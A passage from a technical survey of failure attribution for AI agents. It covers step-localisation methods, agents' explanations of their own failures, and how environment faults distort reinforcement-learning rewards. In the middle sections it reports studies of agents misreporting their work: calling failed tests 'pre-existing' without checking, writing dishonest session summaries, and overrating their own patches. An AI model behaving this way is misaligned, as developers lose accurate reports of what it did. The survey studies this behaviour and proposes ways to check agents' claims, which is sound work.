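Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues replace labelled training runs with a collection of failed runs in which nobody has marked the faulty step. Their method, SOAP, rests on the assumption that most steps are ordinary even in a failed run. A small open model reads the collection, and SOAP saves a list of numbers *v* from the model's activations for each step. A standard matrix decomposition finds the main directions in which these lists vary. SOAP then measures how strongly each step of a new run lines up with a selected group *C* of those directions:

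*q*(*t*) = average over the directions *c* in *C* of ⟨*v*ₜ, *c*⟩²

*S*(*t*) = 1 / (*q*(*t*) + ε)

Here ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A step that fits the usual pattern poorly has a small *q* and so a high score *S*.

The highest score may belong to a late step that only repeats an earlier mistake. SOAP corrects for this using the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each later step draws on earlier ones. For each step *i*, it averages the scores of the later steps, giving more weight to those that draw heavily on *i*. With *B*(*i*) as this average, the final score is:

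*S*\*(*i*) = *S*(*i*) + γ*B*(*i*)

In an invented example, a misreading at step 4 scores 2.0, and the final summary, which repeats the misreading, scores 3.0. If the steps that rely on step 4 average 2.5 and γ is 0.6, step 4's score rises to 3.5. The summary stays at 3.0 because no steps follow it, so SOAP picks step 4.

With Qwen3.5-9B as the reading model, SOAP found the labelled step in 47.6% of the short records and 34.5% of the long ones. ErrorProbe, the strongest competitor on the same model, scored 39.7% and 21.8%. It pairs a model that analyses the run with one that verifies the analysis. The scores are averages over three random splits, each tested on half of each set, or about 63 short and 29 long records.

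SOAP still needs some labels. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues set aside 20% of the runs, about 25 short records and 12 long ones, and used their labelled steps to choose the group of directions, the layers and γ. This choice of directions helped much more on the short records than on the long ones. Before the attention correction, the selected group scored 39.2% on the short records, compared with 12.2% for all directions together. On the long records, the scores were 33.3% and 31.0%.

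Oh and colleagues get a score for each step without any attribution training, by comparing a model after reinforcement learning with the version from before it. For an action *a* in situation *s*, the score is:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = β log( π(*a* | *s*) / π₀(*a* | *s*) )

Here π is the trained model's probability of the action, π₀ is the earlier version's, and β is a constant from training. A low score means that training made the action less likely. Oh and colleagues report that the score finds the faulty step on Who&When almost as well as a method trained for that task. Computing it requires access to both versions of a model, which providers of commercial models rarely give. The score also doesn't identify the cause of a failure if every action scores well.

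### Where critical errors fall

TrajDebug requires the judge to support each suspected error with two exact quotes, one showing the mistake and one showing what it contradicts. The second quote can come from the task, an earlier step or the same step. TrajDebug then checks whether the agent later repaired the error and whether its effects show in the outcome.

This filtering is useful because failed runs contain many errors that don't matter. In 50 failed runs, Qi and colleagues' annotators found 381 errors, an average of 7.6 per run. The agent later repaired 61.9% of the non-critical errors.

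An airline run from tau2-bench shows how the filter can prevent a failure from being wrongly attributed to a tool. At step 25, the agent offered to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline's policy requires the same cabin class for the whole reservation. The booking tool then charged for both flights, and the payment failed. The agent treated this as a payment problem and kept retrying. TrajDebug traced the failure to step 25, as the human annotators had, whereas someone who read only the end of the record might suspect the payment system.

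Qi and colleagues also labelled 486 failed runs, 400 from tau2-bench and 86 from SWE-Bench Pro. Most critical errors happened in the reasoning phase, 60.7% on tau2-bench and 57.1% on SWE-Bench Pro. Planning came next, with 14.8% and 15.6%. Only 6.1% of the critical errors on tau2-bench happened in the action itself.

These are shares of agent errors, because the labels have no category for a faulty tool or environment. Annotators chose from five phases of the agent's work, from planning to verification, and recorded whether the error contradicted the task, the history or the step itself. If 40 of the 400 tau2-bench failures had come from a tool and annotators had put them all under reasoning, the true share for reasoning would be about 51%.

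The same problem applies to defective tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, the annotators received details of the failing tests. An agent that reported "Sample.app", a reasonable answer that the hidden test rejected, could therefore appear in the data as having contradicted the task.

TrajDebug's automatic detector has a category called "Environment Anomaly". It covers rate limits and timeouts, blocked queries, advertisements that hide a page, empty or repeated responses, and tools that can't read their target. It doesn't include a believable but wrong price. The detector could flag some environment faults, but nobody has measured how well, because the human labels contain no such faults to compare with.

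### The methods side by side

The table lists the best figures that each paper reports, unless it names another source. "Short" and "long" are the two parts of Who&When.

| Method | Evidence | Cost | Best step accuracy | Can it answer "environment"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRx, by Barke and colleagues | Broken rules | $0.18 per run with rules written in one go | 82.5% on Flash, 36.4% on Magentic-One | Only for lost connections |
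| FALAT, by Rafi and colleagues | Links between steps and an imagined fix | Several model calls per run | 46.0% short, 29.1% long | No |
| Suspects first, by Sun and colleagues | Two patterns of misbehaviour | 24,657 tokens per long record | 39.7% short, 27.8% long | No |
| AgentDebugger, as Qi and colleagues ran it | A list of error types for each phase | Several model calls per run | 40.5% short, 12.1% long | Not tested |
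| AgenTracer, as Rafi and colleagues report it | Training on artificial failures | Training, then one small model | 37.3% short, 20.7% long | Not tested |
| SOAP, by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | A small model's activations and attention | One reading per step, with no text generated | 47.6% short, 34.5% long | No |
| TrajDebug, by Qi and colleagues | Quoted contradictions and later repairs | At least two model calls per step | 48.4% short, 22.4% long | For visible anomalies, but not tested |

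These accuracies can't be used to rank the methods. The Flash runs have a median of three steps, so guessing a step at random is right about a third of the time. Barke and colleagues took their Magentic-One runs from Who&When but relabelled them by their own definition, and the two labels differ in at least one run. SOAP's figures come from half of the data.

The underlying model also changes the results considerably. In three research teams' tests on the short records, CHIEF, the causal-graph method, scored from 17.5% to 41.3% depending on the model it ran on. Part of that range comes from the teams using different subsets.

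Qi and colleagues offer a fairer comparison because they ran several methods on one model, Qwen3-235B, and seven sets of runs. A plain prompt averaged 25.7% and TrajDebug averaged 34.1%. The other three methods did worse than the plain prompt, with AgentDebugger averaging 23.7%, AgentRx 23.1% and CHIEF 18.8%. However, Qi and colleagues developed TrajDebug themselves, and the other methods may work better with other models.

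A stronger model can also make up for judging without one of these methods. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 31.3% in the same test with a plain prompt. On the short Who&When records, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 52.4% with a plain prompt, higher than any figure in the table, although that test also covered only about half of the records.

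## When the agent explains its own failure

Most attribution methods can't identify the environment as the cause of a failure, but the agent often blames it. A coding agent may end its report by calling a failed test "pre-existing", and an agent that couldn't book a flight may say that the server was down. This explanation takes almost no extra work to get, and it comes from a model that read the tool responses during the run. But the same model also made the decisions, so it may favour causes outside itself.

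### The same failure in two roles

Actor-observer asymmetry is people's tendency to blame circumstances for their own failures and character for other people's. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, tested whether language models do the same.

GPT-5.1 wrote 200 short records of failed work in ten domains, including coding, translation and customer service, under instructions to leave the cause of each failure open. Half of the records show a user and an agent, and the other half show one agent instructing another. In one record, an agent asks another to "clean up" a file that contains dead imports and unused functions. The second agent deletes 12 lines and updates no tests. The request may have been too vague, or the second agent may have skipped an obvious safeguard.

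Each tested model read every record twice, once with a prompt saying that it had done the work itself and once with a prompt saying that it was reviewing another agent's work. The model then had to choose between an internal cause (the agent) and an external one (anything else). The table, calculated from the published counts, shows how many records out of 100 each model blamed on an external cause.

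| Model | User and agent: own work | User and agent: reviewing | Two agents: own work | Two agents: reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 1 | 55 | 35 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 6 | 57 | 44 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 63 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15 | 4 | 61 | 38 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45 | 20 | 65 | 39 |
| QwQ-32B | 23 | 8 | 68 | 47 |

Every model blamed external causes more often when it took the work to be its own. The gap was 13 to 26 points on the two-agent records and 4 to 25 points on the others. Random variation between two answers would change verdicts equally often in both directions, but most changes went the same way. Chance could easily explain the result only for GPT-5.1 on the user records, where five verdicts changed in the expected direction and one in the opposite.

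The records don't establish the true cause of each failure, so the test can't show which role gave the better answer. The reviewer may be too harsh, or the agent may be too lenient on itself. The models also had no option to answer "both" or "unclear". In many records, the possible external cause was a vague request, so the results may not apply to broken tools. The tested models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

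### Training a model to give one answer

Li and colleagues then trained a model, ReTAS, to give the same explanation in both roles. This required failures with a known cause, so they used a two-stage system in which the first stage retrieves evidence for a question and the second uses it to work out an answer. A failure is labeled external to the answering agent if the first stage missed necessary evidence, and internal if the evidence was complete but the answer was wrong. A third label covers correct answers.

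For each question, GPT-5.1 wrote two example explanations, one as a defensive agent and one as a critical reviewer. In each, it started with a reaction typical of the role, such as the agent complaining about missing data, then checked that reaction against the evidence and gave a verdict. Both explanations had to reach the same verdict.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on these examples. They then used reinforcement learning on groups of eight answers per question, with this reward:

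*R* = *R*₁ + 2*R*₂ + 4*R*₃

*R*₁ rewards the three-step format, *R*₂ the correct cause and *R*₃ the correct final answer. The table shows results on questions about financial reports (FinQA) and on database queries (Spider). "Shifted blame" is the share of cases in which the model attributed the failure to an external cause when acting as the agent but to an internal one when acting as the reviewer.

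| Method, all on Qwen3-4B | FinQA: right cause | FinQA: shifted blame | Spider: right cause | Spider: shifted blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two roles | 50.0% | 22.7% | 35.4% | 22.2% |
| Three-step prompt, no training | 57.6% | 14.1% | 45.8% | 15.6% |
| ReTAS | 71.2% | 5.4% | 61.4% | 10.2% |

Without the reward for naming the correct cause, the rate of shifted blame on FinQA rose from 5.4% to 16.8%. Although ReTAS was trained only on financial questions, it also shifted blame less often on the ambiguous two-agent records, in 11 of 100 cases compared with 29 for untrained Qwen3-4B.

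ReTAS's results on Spider are weaker than they look. Of the 1,034 test cases, 672 are correct answers, so a rule that always reported no fault would be right 65% of the time, more often than ReTAS. On the 362 failures alone, a rule that always blamed the answering agent would be right 77% of the time. On FinQA, ReTAS beats both rules.

In the two-role method, the prompts told the model to act as a defensive agent or a critical reviewer, so a model that blamed missing data was partly following instructions. The prompts for the ambiguous records only assigned authorship, so that test is better evidence that the bias arises without such instructions.

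The verdicts from the two roles can also agree and still be wrong. A model that always blamed the agent would give the same verdict in both roles, even when a broken tool caused the failure.

### Rating its own patch

In the ambiguous records, GPT-5.1 had written the work, so the models were only playing the role of the agent. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested models on their own work. A model wrote a patch for a task from SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, and rated the patch's correctness from 0 to 10. Hidden tests then showed whether the patch worked.

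The researchers changed only where the patch appeared. In the baseline, it was part of the user's message in a new conversation. In the other two, the model rated the patch either in the response where it wrote it or in its next response.

The ratings' AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, was 0.99 in the baseline, where the model rated the patch in a new conversation. When the patch appeared as the model's own earlier output, the AUROC was 0.92 if the model rated it in its next response and 0.89 if it did so in the same response. Ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones.

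Telling the model that it had written the patch had little effect by itself. The bias appeared when the patch was in the model's own part of the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually written it. Li and colleagues, by contrast, got a large effect just by telling the model whose work it was, possibly because their records had no right answer, so a small influence could decide the verdict.

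Khullar and colleagues measured ratings of quality rather than explanations of failure, but an agent that overrates its own patch has more reason to look elsewhere for the cause when a test fails.

### Failed tests that agents call pre-existing

The best direct evidence from coding agents comes from *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten agents on 73 tasks in which a software feature grows over 2 to 10 stages. Each agent continued from its own code at each stage and got no feedback from the hidden tests.

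Agents wrote and ran their own tests, and the last test failed in 367 stages. In 321 of these (87.5%), the agent stated that the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. The agent had checked this claim in only 23 of the 321, by running the same test on the stage's starting code. Three language models labelled this behaviour by majority vote, and their labels matched the first author's in 41 of 44 sampled cases.

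An unchecked claim can still be true. The agent's code passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour in 45.2% of the 367 stages with a failed self-test, or about 166 stages. The agent dismissed the failure in all but 46 of the 367. Depending on how those 46 turned out, the code passed in between 37% and 52% of the stages with a dismissed failure. In the stages that passed, the new feature worked and the self-test was wrong or concerned something else, although the agent might still have broken existing behaviour.

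A developer can learn very little from an agent's claim that a failure was unrelated or pre-existing, because agents make that claim in 87.5% of these failures. If 40% of the failures really were unrelated or pre-existing, and agents said so in every one of those cases, the claim would still be true only about 46% of the time (0.40 / 0.875).

The test needs to run on the code as it was before the agent's first edit. The code at the start of the current stage includes the agent's earlier work, so a failure that already exists there can still be the agent's fault. Wang and colleagues found that 72.9% of failed later stages involved defects from earlier stages, and that agents missed an earlier failure 94.9% of the time.

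Other evidence suggests that agents often do break working code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models on long chains of coding requests. When a chain first failed, the agent had implemented the request but broken something else in 37% to 55% of cases, depending on the model. Model judges assigned these labels, so the figures are approximate. In *FeatureArc*, only 3.3% of runs whose new feature worked at the end had broken older behaviour, but that figure excludes runs whose new feature failed.

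### Whether stated causes match the logs

There is little direct evidence on how often an agent's stated cause is true. *FeatureArc* counts claims that agents didn't check, not claims that were false.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared agents' reports with the records of real programming sessions. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or didn't support. The 37% covers all kinds of claims, including "done" when part of the work was missing.

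They also examined 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then withdrawn or corrected. In 25 of these, the agent had presented a cause that the evidence didn't establish. In one session, an audio app produced no sound, and the agent reported that a browser function creates a stream without audio data. A helper agent had only suggested this as a possibility, and none of the later tests isolated that function as the cause. In another session, the agent said a message was missing because a tool called Fractor doesn't print it in dry-run mode. The user replied with dry-run output that contained the message.

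These 25 claims are 7.4% of the sample, but this isn't the error rate of agents' explanations, because the sample contains only claims that went wrong and leaves out false ones that no user noticed.

Newer models seem to hide failures less often. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes a test in which a model summarises a coding session with failing tests and unfinished features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary in 65.2% of cases, Fable 5 in 4.6% and Opus 4.8 in 3.7%. The test measures whether the model admits the failures, not whether it explains them correctly.

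Counting suspicious phrases doesn't help either, because true and false excuses use the same words. *Agent Scope Evasion*, an anonymous page on Knowledge Space, reports that a script found 73 uses of phrases such as "not caused by my changes" in 17 days of one user's sessions. The page gives no sign that anyone checked which of these excuses were true.

### When the agent is right

In one run from *ANTE* (2026), an agent reported that 13 tests failed without its change. All of them involved network errors from an outside web service, and the agent concluded that its change had added no failures. This is a good explanation because it is based on a comparison that someone else can repeat.

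External causes are also too common for a developer to ignore. In Li and colleagues' test data, the retrieval stage missed necessary evidence in 277 of 760 failures on FinQA (36%) and 84 of 362 on Spider (23%). Reviewers have confirmed many defective tests in widely used benchmarks, so an agent that blames a test will sometimes be right.

Outside observers can make the opposite mistake and blame the model for a software bug, as with the Claude Code bug that made the model seem forgetful. Willison (2026) concluded from Anthropic's account that the models were not at fault.

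The agent's account also covers problems that don't show in the final score. If a service times out twice and works on the third try, the run can pass, and the developer learns about the timeouts only if the agent reports them or the log records them.

Training a model never to blame its tools would remove these reports. If the environment caused 15 of 100 failures, a model that always blamed itself would be right about the other 85 but would never report the 15 environment faults to the developer. GPT-5.1 already tends to blame the agent rather than the user. It blamed the agent in both roles for 94 of the 100 ambiguous user records, which it had written so that the user's request could equally be at fault. A reward for naming the correct cause, like the one in ReTAS, avoids this problem if the training data includes enough real environment faults.

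### Checking the agent's claim

The claim is best treated as a lead, and a developer can check it in four steps.

1. **Ask for the call.** Ask the agent which component failed, which call shows it and what the correct output would have been. Use a neutral question such as "what caused the failure?", because "what was wrong with the tool?" invites the agent to blame the tool. If the agent can't name a call, record the claim as unsupported.

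2. **Find the call in the harness's log.** The agent may be working from a shortened version of the conversation. In a case from *Compaction as Epistemic Failure*, a time limit killed a script before it could save its output, but the summary of the session recorded the partial results as complete. A later session then treated them as confirmed. The log should also be searched for errors that the agent left out, a check that *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* includes in its review procedure.

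3. **Repeat the call outside the run.** Send a tool the same arguments from a clean environment, with the same safeguards as for any replayed call. For a failed test, run it several times on the agent's code and on the code from before the agent's first edit.

4. **Ask a separate judge.** Start a new conversation and put the record in the user's message, as in Khullar and colleagues' baseline. Leave out who did the work and the agent's closing explanation, but keep its reasoning at each step. Allow the answers "both" and "unclear".

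A language model can do much of the second step. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a report, the record of the work and a set of checks based on the types of false claim they had found. It caught 87% of the unsupported claims, and 91% of its flags were right. With only a one-line request to look for unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its flags were right. The model should check the claimed cause first, because failed coding runs contain many false statements. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* found about 25 per failed run, only about one of which was directly linked to a defect.

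The third step gives the strongest evidence when the claim concerns a test:

| On the original code | On the agent's code | What this supports |
|---|---|---|
| Fails every time | Fails with the same error | The failure is pre-existing, if the test covers behaviour that already existed |
| Passes every time | Fails every time | The agent's change caused the failure |
| Fails sometimes | Fails about as often | The test is flaky |
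| Fails every time | Fails with a different error | Unclear, because the old fault may hide a new one |

The condition in the first row matters because a test for a new feature should fail on the original code, where the feature doesn't exist yet. If an agent calls such a failure pre-existing, the statement is true but doesn't excuse the agent.

A few repeats are not enough to rule out a flaky test. If a test fails 10% of the time on sound code, three runs will all pass 73% of the time. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

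The judge comes last because outside judges often pick the wrong step, while anyone can verify the result of a repeated call. A new conversation seems to matter more than a different model, since Khullar and colleagues' models judged their own patches well when they read them in a new context. Adding a reviewer role is not a substitute for a new conversation. On FinQA, asking in two roles instead of one changed the accuracy of three larger models by only −0.6 to +3.1 points.

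In the filter example, suppose the agent blames the price tool and cites the call that returned $41.00. The log shows that price, and a repeated call also returns $41.00, while the supplier lists the filter at $14.00. The agent's claim is true in both versions of the run, but in the invoice version it leaves out the agent's own failure to notice the error.

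## Keeping environment faults out of the training signal

A developer who blames the wrong component for one failed run loses some time, but the same mistake in training changes the model. If a server crash ends a run in which the model made good decisions, and the grader records a reward of 0 instead of 1 (a false negative reward), reinforcement learning makes those decisions less likely.

Rewards affected by environment faults can be common. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a check on a sample of runs from early in the training of KAT-Coder, a coding model. About 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox, the isolated machine where the agent's code runs. The report gives this as the reason adjusting the training settings had not been enough to improve the reward. Repairs cut the rate to below 2%, and training collapsed about a tenth as often, though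 a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

### How a crash becomes reward noise

Let *r*(τ) be the reward that a run τ deserves, and let ρ(τ) be the probability that an environment fault spoils the run and turns its reward into 0. The reward that the trainer can expect to see is:

E[observed reward] = (1 − ρ(τ)) *r*(τ)

If ρ is the same for every run, all expected rewards shrink by the same factor. With ρ at 20%, a strategy that works 80% of the time scores 0.64 on average, and one that works 70% of the time scores 0.56. The better strategy still scores higher, but the gap is 0.08 instead of 0.10. Two identical sound runs can also get different rewards, so detecting the gap takes more runs.

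In practice, ρ grows with the length of the run, because every call can fail. If each call fails with probability *f* and any fault ruins the run, a run with *n* calls has ρ = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The table shows the effect of a 2% fault rate on two invented strategies for the same task.

| Strategy | True success rate | Runs without a fault | Average observed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 calls | 80% | 0.98¹² = 78% | 0.63 |
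| 2 calls | 70% | 0.98² = 96% | 0.67 |

The trainer now favours the 2-call strategy, although it is worse at the task. The ranking flips once the fault rate passes about 1.3% per call. In the filter example, the longer strategy's extra calls might be the ones that look up the invoice and check the price again.

Many agents make far more than 12 calls. In *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, averaged 42.5 turns per run. At a fault rate of 2% per turn, 42% of runs that long would finish without a fault.

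The low reward for the long strategy can be correct. If the deployed tools also fail on 2% of calls and every fault there also makes the task fail, the 2-call strategy does succeed more often. The reward is misleading when the training environment breaks more often than the deployed one, or in ways that the deployed one doesn't.

When the error rates are known, a trainer can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) does this for a grader that rejects a share α of correct answers and accepts a share β of wrong ones:

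corrected reward = (observed reward − β) / (1 − α − β)

In a test on maths problems with α at 20% and β at 10%, training with the corrected rewards did almost as well as training with perfect ones, averaged over six benchmarks. That test used the same rates for every answer. To remove the bias towards short runs, a trainer would have to divide each run's reward by its own 1 − ρ, so that a pass counts as 1.27 after 12 calls and 1.04 after 2. Few trainers know these probabilities, but the software often detects which runs crashed, so removing those runs is easier.

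### Removing broken runs before scoring

Many trainers use a method called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the trainer compares each run with its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the run's decisions more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If *k* of *n* runs pass, Pu and colleagues show that the advantages are:

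passing run: +√((*n* − *k*) / *k*)

failing run: −√(*k* / (*n* − *k*))

When every run in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group has no effect on the model.

Pu and colleagues add a rule they call quarantine, which removes a run from training if the server broke it. The rule sorts runs by what caused them to end, which is difficult because their agent writes and executes its own code and can therefore cause nearly every failure that the server can.

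| Agent's doing: the run scores 0 | Server's doing: the run goes into quarantine |
|---|---|
| An infinite loop or a harmful pattern of calls leads to a timeout | A worker process crashes or stops responding |
| The run's own code uses up its memory | Another run on the same worker uses up the memory |
| The run's requests corrupt only its own state | Corruption spreads from one run to another |
| The final answer is wrong | A request fails inside the infrastructure |

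Take a group of eight runs with four passes, two real failures and two server crashes. The trainer can treat the crashes in three ways:

| Treatment of the two crashes | Each pass | Each real failure | Each crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score them 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Remove them, then compare the other six runs | +0.71 | −1.41 | no effect |
| Score them 0, then leave them out of the update | +1.00 | −1.00 | no effect |

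Scoring the crashes 0 penalises them as heavily as the real failures. If both crashed runs would have passed on a working server, each should have received an advantage of +0.58. Removing the crashes before comparing the runs avoids this penalty. It also increases the penalty for the real failures, because two of six runs now score 0 instead of four of eight.

Removing the crashed runs only after scoring fixes just part of the problem. They no longer affect the update directly, but they have already lowered the group's mean. The scores of the four passes and two failures then add up to +2 instead of 0, which biases the update towards whatever this group happened to do. Pu and colleagues therefore remove the crashed runs before scoring.

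Other training teams have reached similar solutions. *iCoder-27B* (2026), a report on an industrial coding model, warns that scoring every broken run 0 penalises the whole family of tasks that depends on the broken service, and that the resulting scores look the same as those caused by a lasting lack of skill. The training software now retries first. If that fails, it marks the run with a value outside the normal reward range and excludes it from the group statistics and the update. *ClawGym II* (2026) does the same for explicit sandbox failures, such as a connection error or a sandbox that doesn't start.

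A false 0 does the most damage on a task the model has already mastered. If all 32 runs in a group pass, their advantages are zero. If one of those runs crashes and scores 0, its advantage is −5.57, while the 31 passes get +0.18 each, so the largest push in the group is against a sound run. At a crash rate of 1%, more than a quarter of such groups contain a crash. Groups on mastered tasks dominate late in training, and in the AppWorld runs the average training reward rose above 0.99.

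Removing a crashed run doesn't replace the pass it might have produced. On a hard task that the agent solves 5% of the time, a group of eight runs contains at least one pass 34% of the time. If a fifth of the runs crash, that chance falls to 28%, whether the trainer scores the crashes 0 or removes them. Only rerunning the crashed runs can make up the difference, which is a good reason to retry first.

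### What the quarantine rule achieved

Before Pu and colleagues stabilised their servers, similar training runs levelled off at about 47% of AppWorld test tasks completed. Afterwards, comparable runs reached 73 to 74%. This gain of about 26 points is larger than the effect of any training choice they tested. The most harmful choice, using each batch of runs for two smaller updates instead of one, lowered the score by 17.4 points.

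The whole gain can't be attributed to quarantine, because the same work also gave each worker a memory cap, replaced unhealthy workers and isolated the state of each run. Pu and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of fewer false negative rewards from that of fewer lost runs. They also didn't record how many runs they quarantined, and they didn't train a comparison model with all those runs scored 0, which would have shown how much removing them mattered.

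The rule is also a heuristic, because the server has to classify each fault as its own or the agent's. If it wrongly attributes a fault to the agent, a sound run scores 0, as it would have without the rule. If it wrongly attributes a fault to itself, a real failure is dropped and the group's pass rate comes out too high. For example, a strategy might pass 50% of the time, fail normally 10% of the time and crash the worker 40% of the time. If the server attributes every crash to itself, the strategy appears to pass 83% of the time. Training would then favor it over a strategy that passes 60% of the time and never crashes the worker.

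The iCoder project had a crash with this kind of mixed cause. The training software ran out of memory, which looks like an infrastructure fault, but the trigger was the model's long, repetitive responses, whose reward was close to zero anyway. The developers fixed the crash by limiting response length. If they had only removed the affected runs, training would not have discouraged the model from repeating itself.

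Runs that hit a length limit need their own rule, because the trainer sets the limit but the agent is usually responsible for how long the run gets. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, reports that penalising cut-off responses acts as noise, and that leaving them out helps when the limit is short but not when it is long. In their own coding experiment, Pu and colleagues gave −0.2 to runs that crashed, timed out or produced no usable patch, and 0 to a wrong patch. A server crash that the software attributed to the agent would therefore be penalised more than a wrong patch.

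### Training while tools fail at random

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, tested how many tool failures training can tolerate. Their agent plans trips within a budget, using six search tools on a local database. In each training run, every tool call had the same chance of returning a message that the tool was unavailable. They varied this chance from 0 to 10% across runs of a 3-billion-parameter model, then tested each trained model with working tools.

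The final success rate hardly changed at failure rates up to 5%. At 10%, the model learned more slowly and less steadily, and did worse on every measure in the final test. Wu and colleagues conclude that too many faults leave the agent with too few successful runs to learn from.

The 5% result is better than the formula for fatal faults suggests. The example runs used to prepare the model had about nine tool calls each, so a 5% fault rate per call affects 38% of runs and a 10% rate affects 62%. If every fault had ruined its run, the model would have lost more than a third of its successes at the 5% rate. The agent could probably repeat a failed call, because the failures hit individual calls at random.

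The experiment covers only one model size and one kind of fault, an explicit error. It has no comparison in which the trainer removed the affected runs, so it doesn't show whether quarantine would have helped at 10%. The final test used working tools, so it also doesn't show whether the models trained with failures got better at handling them.

### The case for leaving faults in

Deployed tools fail, and an agent trained only with perfect tools has had no reason to learn to retry. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore add faults to training on purpose. To make the faults realistic, they ran agents on nine public benchmarks and collected 177,700 tool responses, of which 24,510 (14%) were errors. Unavailable servers made up 33.6% of the errors, refused permissions 17.9% and timeouts 14.7%. Another 10.2% were invalid arguments, which are usually the agent's own mistake.

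Their method has four steps:

1. They build 557 practice environments and replace 20% of the tool responses with errors, spread evenly over eight types. They keep a task with faults only if a program can verify that a recovery exists.
2. Nine models attempt the tasks. Another model compares successful and failed runs of the same task and writes short recovery rules, such as when to retry and when to ask the user.
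3. The model in training, Qwen3-8B, gets a matching rule as a hint. It then continues from its first wrong turn, starts the task again or receives the rule as a correction from a simulated user. The continuations that succeed become training examples, without the hint.
4. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts each task eight times, twice with faults. All eight runs share one group mean. The software also compares how likely the agent's actions are with and without the recovery rule in its prompt, and reinforces actions that the rule favours.

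Sharing the group mean can heavily penalize a failure to recover. If one run with a fault fails and the other seven pass, the failed run's advantage is −2.65. A false 0 on a mastered task is so damaging for the same reason. Penalizing the failed run is fair only if the agent could have recovered, so the check in step 1 is essential. That check covers the practice environments, but the reinforcement learning in step 4 uses a separate pool of 2,500 tasks.

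The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on two sets of customer-service and everyday tasks, with working and faulty tools. EnvScaler is a training method that uses many artificial environments without added faults.

| Model | tau2-bench, working tools | tau2-bench, faulty tools | VitaBench, working tools | VitaBench, faulty tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before this training | 26.2 | 14.1 | 11.4 | 3.3 |
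| EnvScaler, 8B | 37.9 | 20.8 | 15.8 | 5.0 |
| Agent-Reflex, 8B | 62.1 | 38.4 | 17.5 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.0 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 45.0 |

Agent-Reflex does better than the other small models in all four columns, so training with faults didn't reduce its performance with working tools. On tau2-bench, it kept 62% of its score when the tools were faulty, compared with 55% for EnvScaler, but most of its advantage there comes from being better at the tasks in general. On VitaBench, it kept 54% and EnvScaler kept 32%, which is stronger evidence that it recovers better from faults. These ratios exaggerate the loss for every model, because the score with faulty tools also requires that the fault never threw the agent off course.

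Dong and colleagues removed five parts of the method one at a time, and each removal lowered the scores. None of these versions removed only the faults from training, so the effect of the faults remains unknown. Changing the share of runs with faults made little difference.

*Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) takes a similar approach but gradually makes the faults harder, and includes misleading tool responses as well as errors. Its 8-billion-parameter model scored 37.6 on the noisy version of tau2-bench, averaged over faulty tools and confusing users, compared with 45.9 for Agent-Reflex. However, it had trained on the same kinds of tasks as those in the test.

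### When to keep a fault and when to remove it

Quarantine suits faults that the agent couldn't have handled, while fault training suits faults that it could have handled and will meet again. *Bench2Robust* (2026) helps with this choice because it sorts its injected failures by whether the agent can recover by retrying, by switching to another tool, or not at all.

| What happened | Could the agent have recovered? | Treatment |
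|---|---|---|
| The worker died, or another run used up its memory | No | Run it again, or remove it before scoring |
| The agent's own loop or memory use ended the run | Yes | Score it 0 |
| A timeout or rate limit that also occurs in deployment | Yes, by retrying or switching | Keep it and score the result |
| The only suitable tool stayed down | No, but it could report the problem | Keep it if the grader rewards an honest report, otherwise remove it |
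| Wrong price, with an invoice that contradicts it | Yes, by asking | Keep it, and the 0 is fair |
| Wrong price, with nothing to contradict it | No | Remove it and repair the tool |

A trainer who keeps faults also has to choose how often they occur. If deployed tools fail on 0.2% of calls but the training environment fails on 2%, training favors the 2-call strategy in the earlier example, even though at the deployed rate it would succeed 70% of the time and the 12-call strategy 78%. Limiting the faults to a minority of runs, as Dong and colleagues do, reduces this bias.

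The last row of the table is the hardest to apply, because no component reports an error when a tool returns a wrong price. *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering from failures during agent training, points out that an environment failure can change the meaning of a training sample as well as delay it. But it covers only detected failures, not silent corruption. Someone has to check the tool itself to find a silent fault, as in the audits of tools against their documentation.

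### Silent faults between the environment and the trainer

Faults can also enter the data after a sound environment has produced it. In large training systems, the environment and the trainer often run on different machines, and every observation, action and reward passes between them. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (Gou and Lu, 2026) tested which checks detect faults in this transfer. The tests used four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum and moving a robot arm, not language models.

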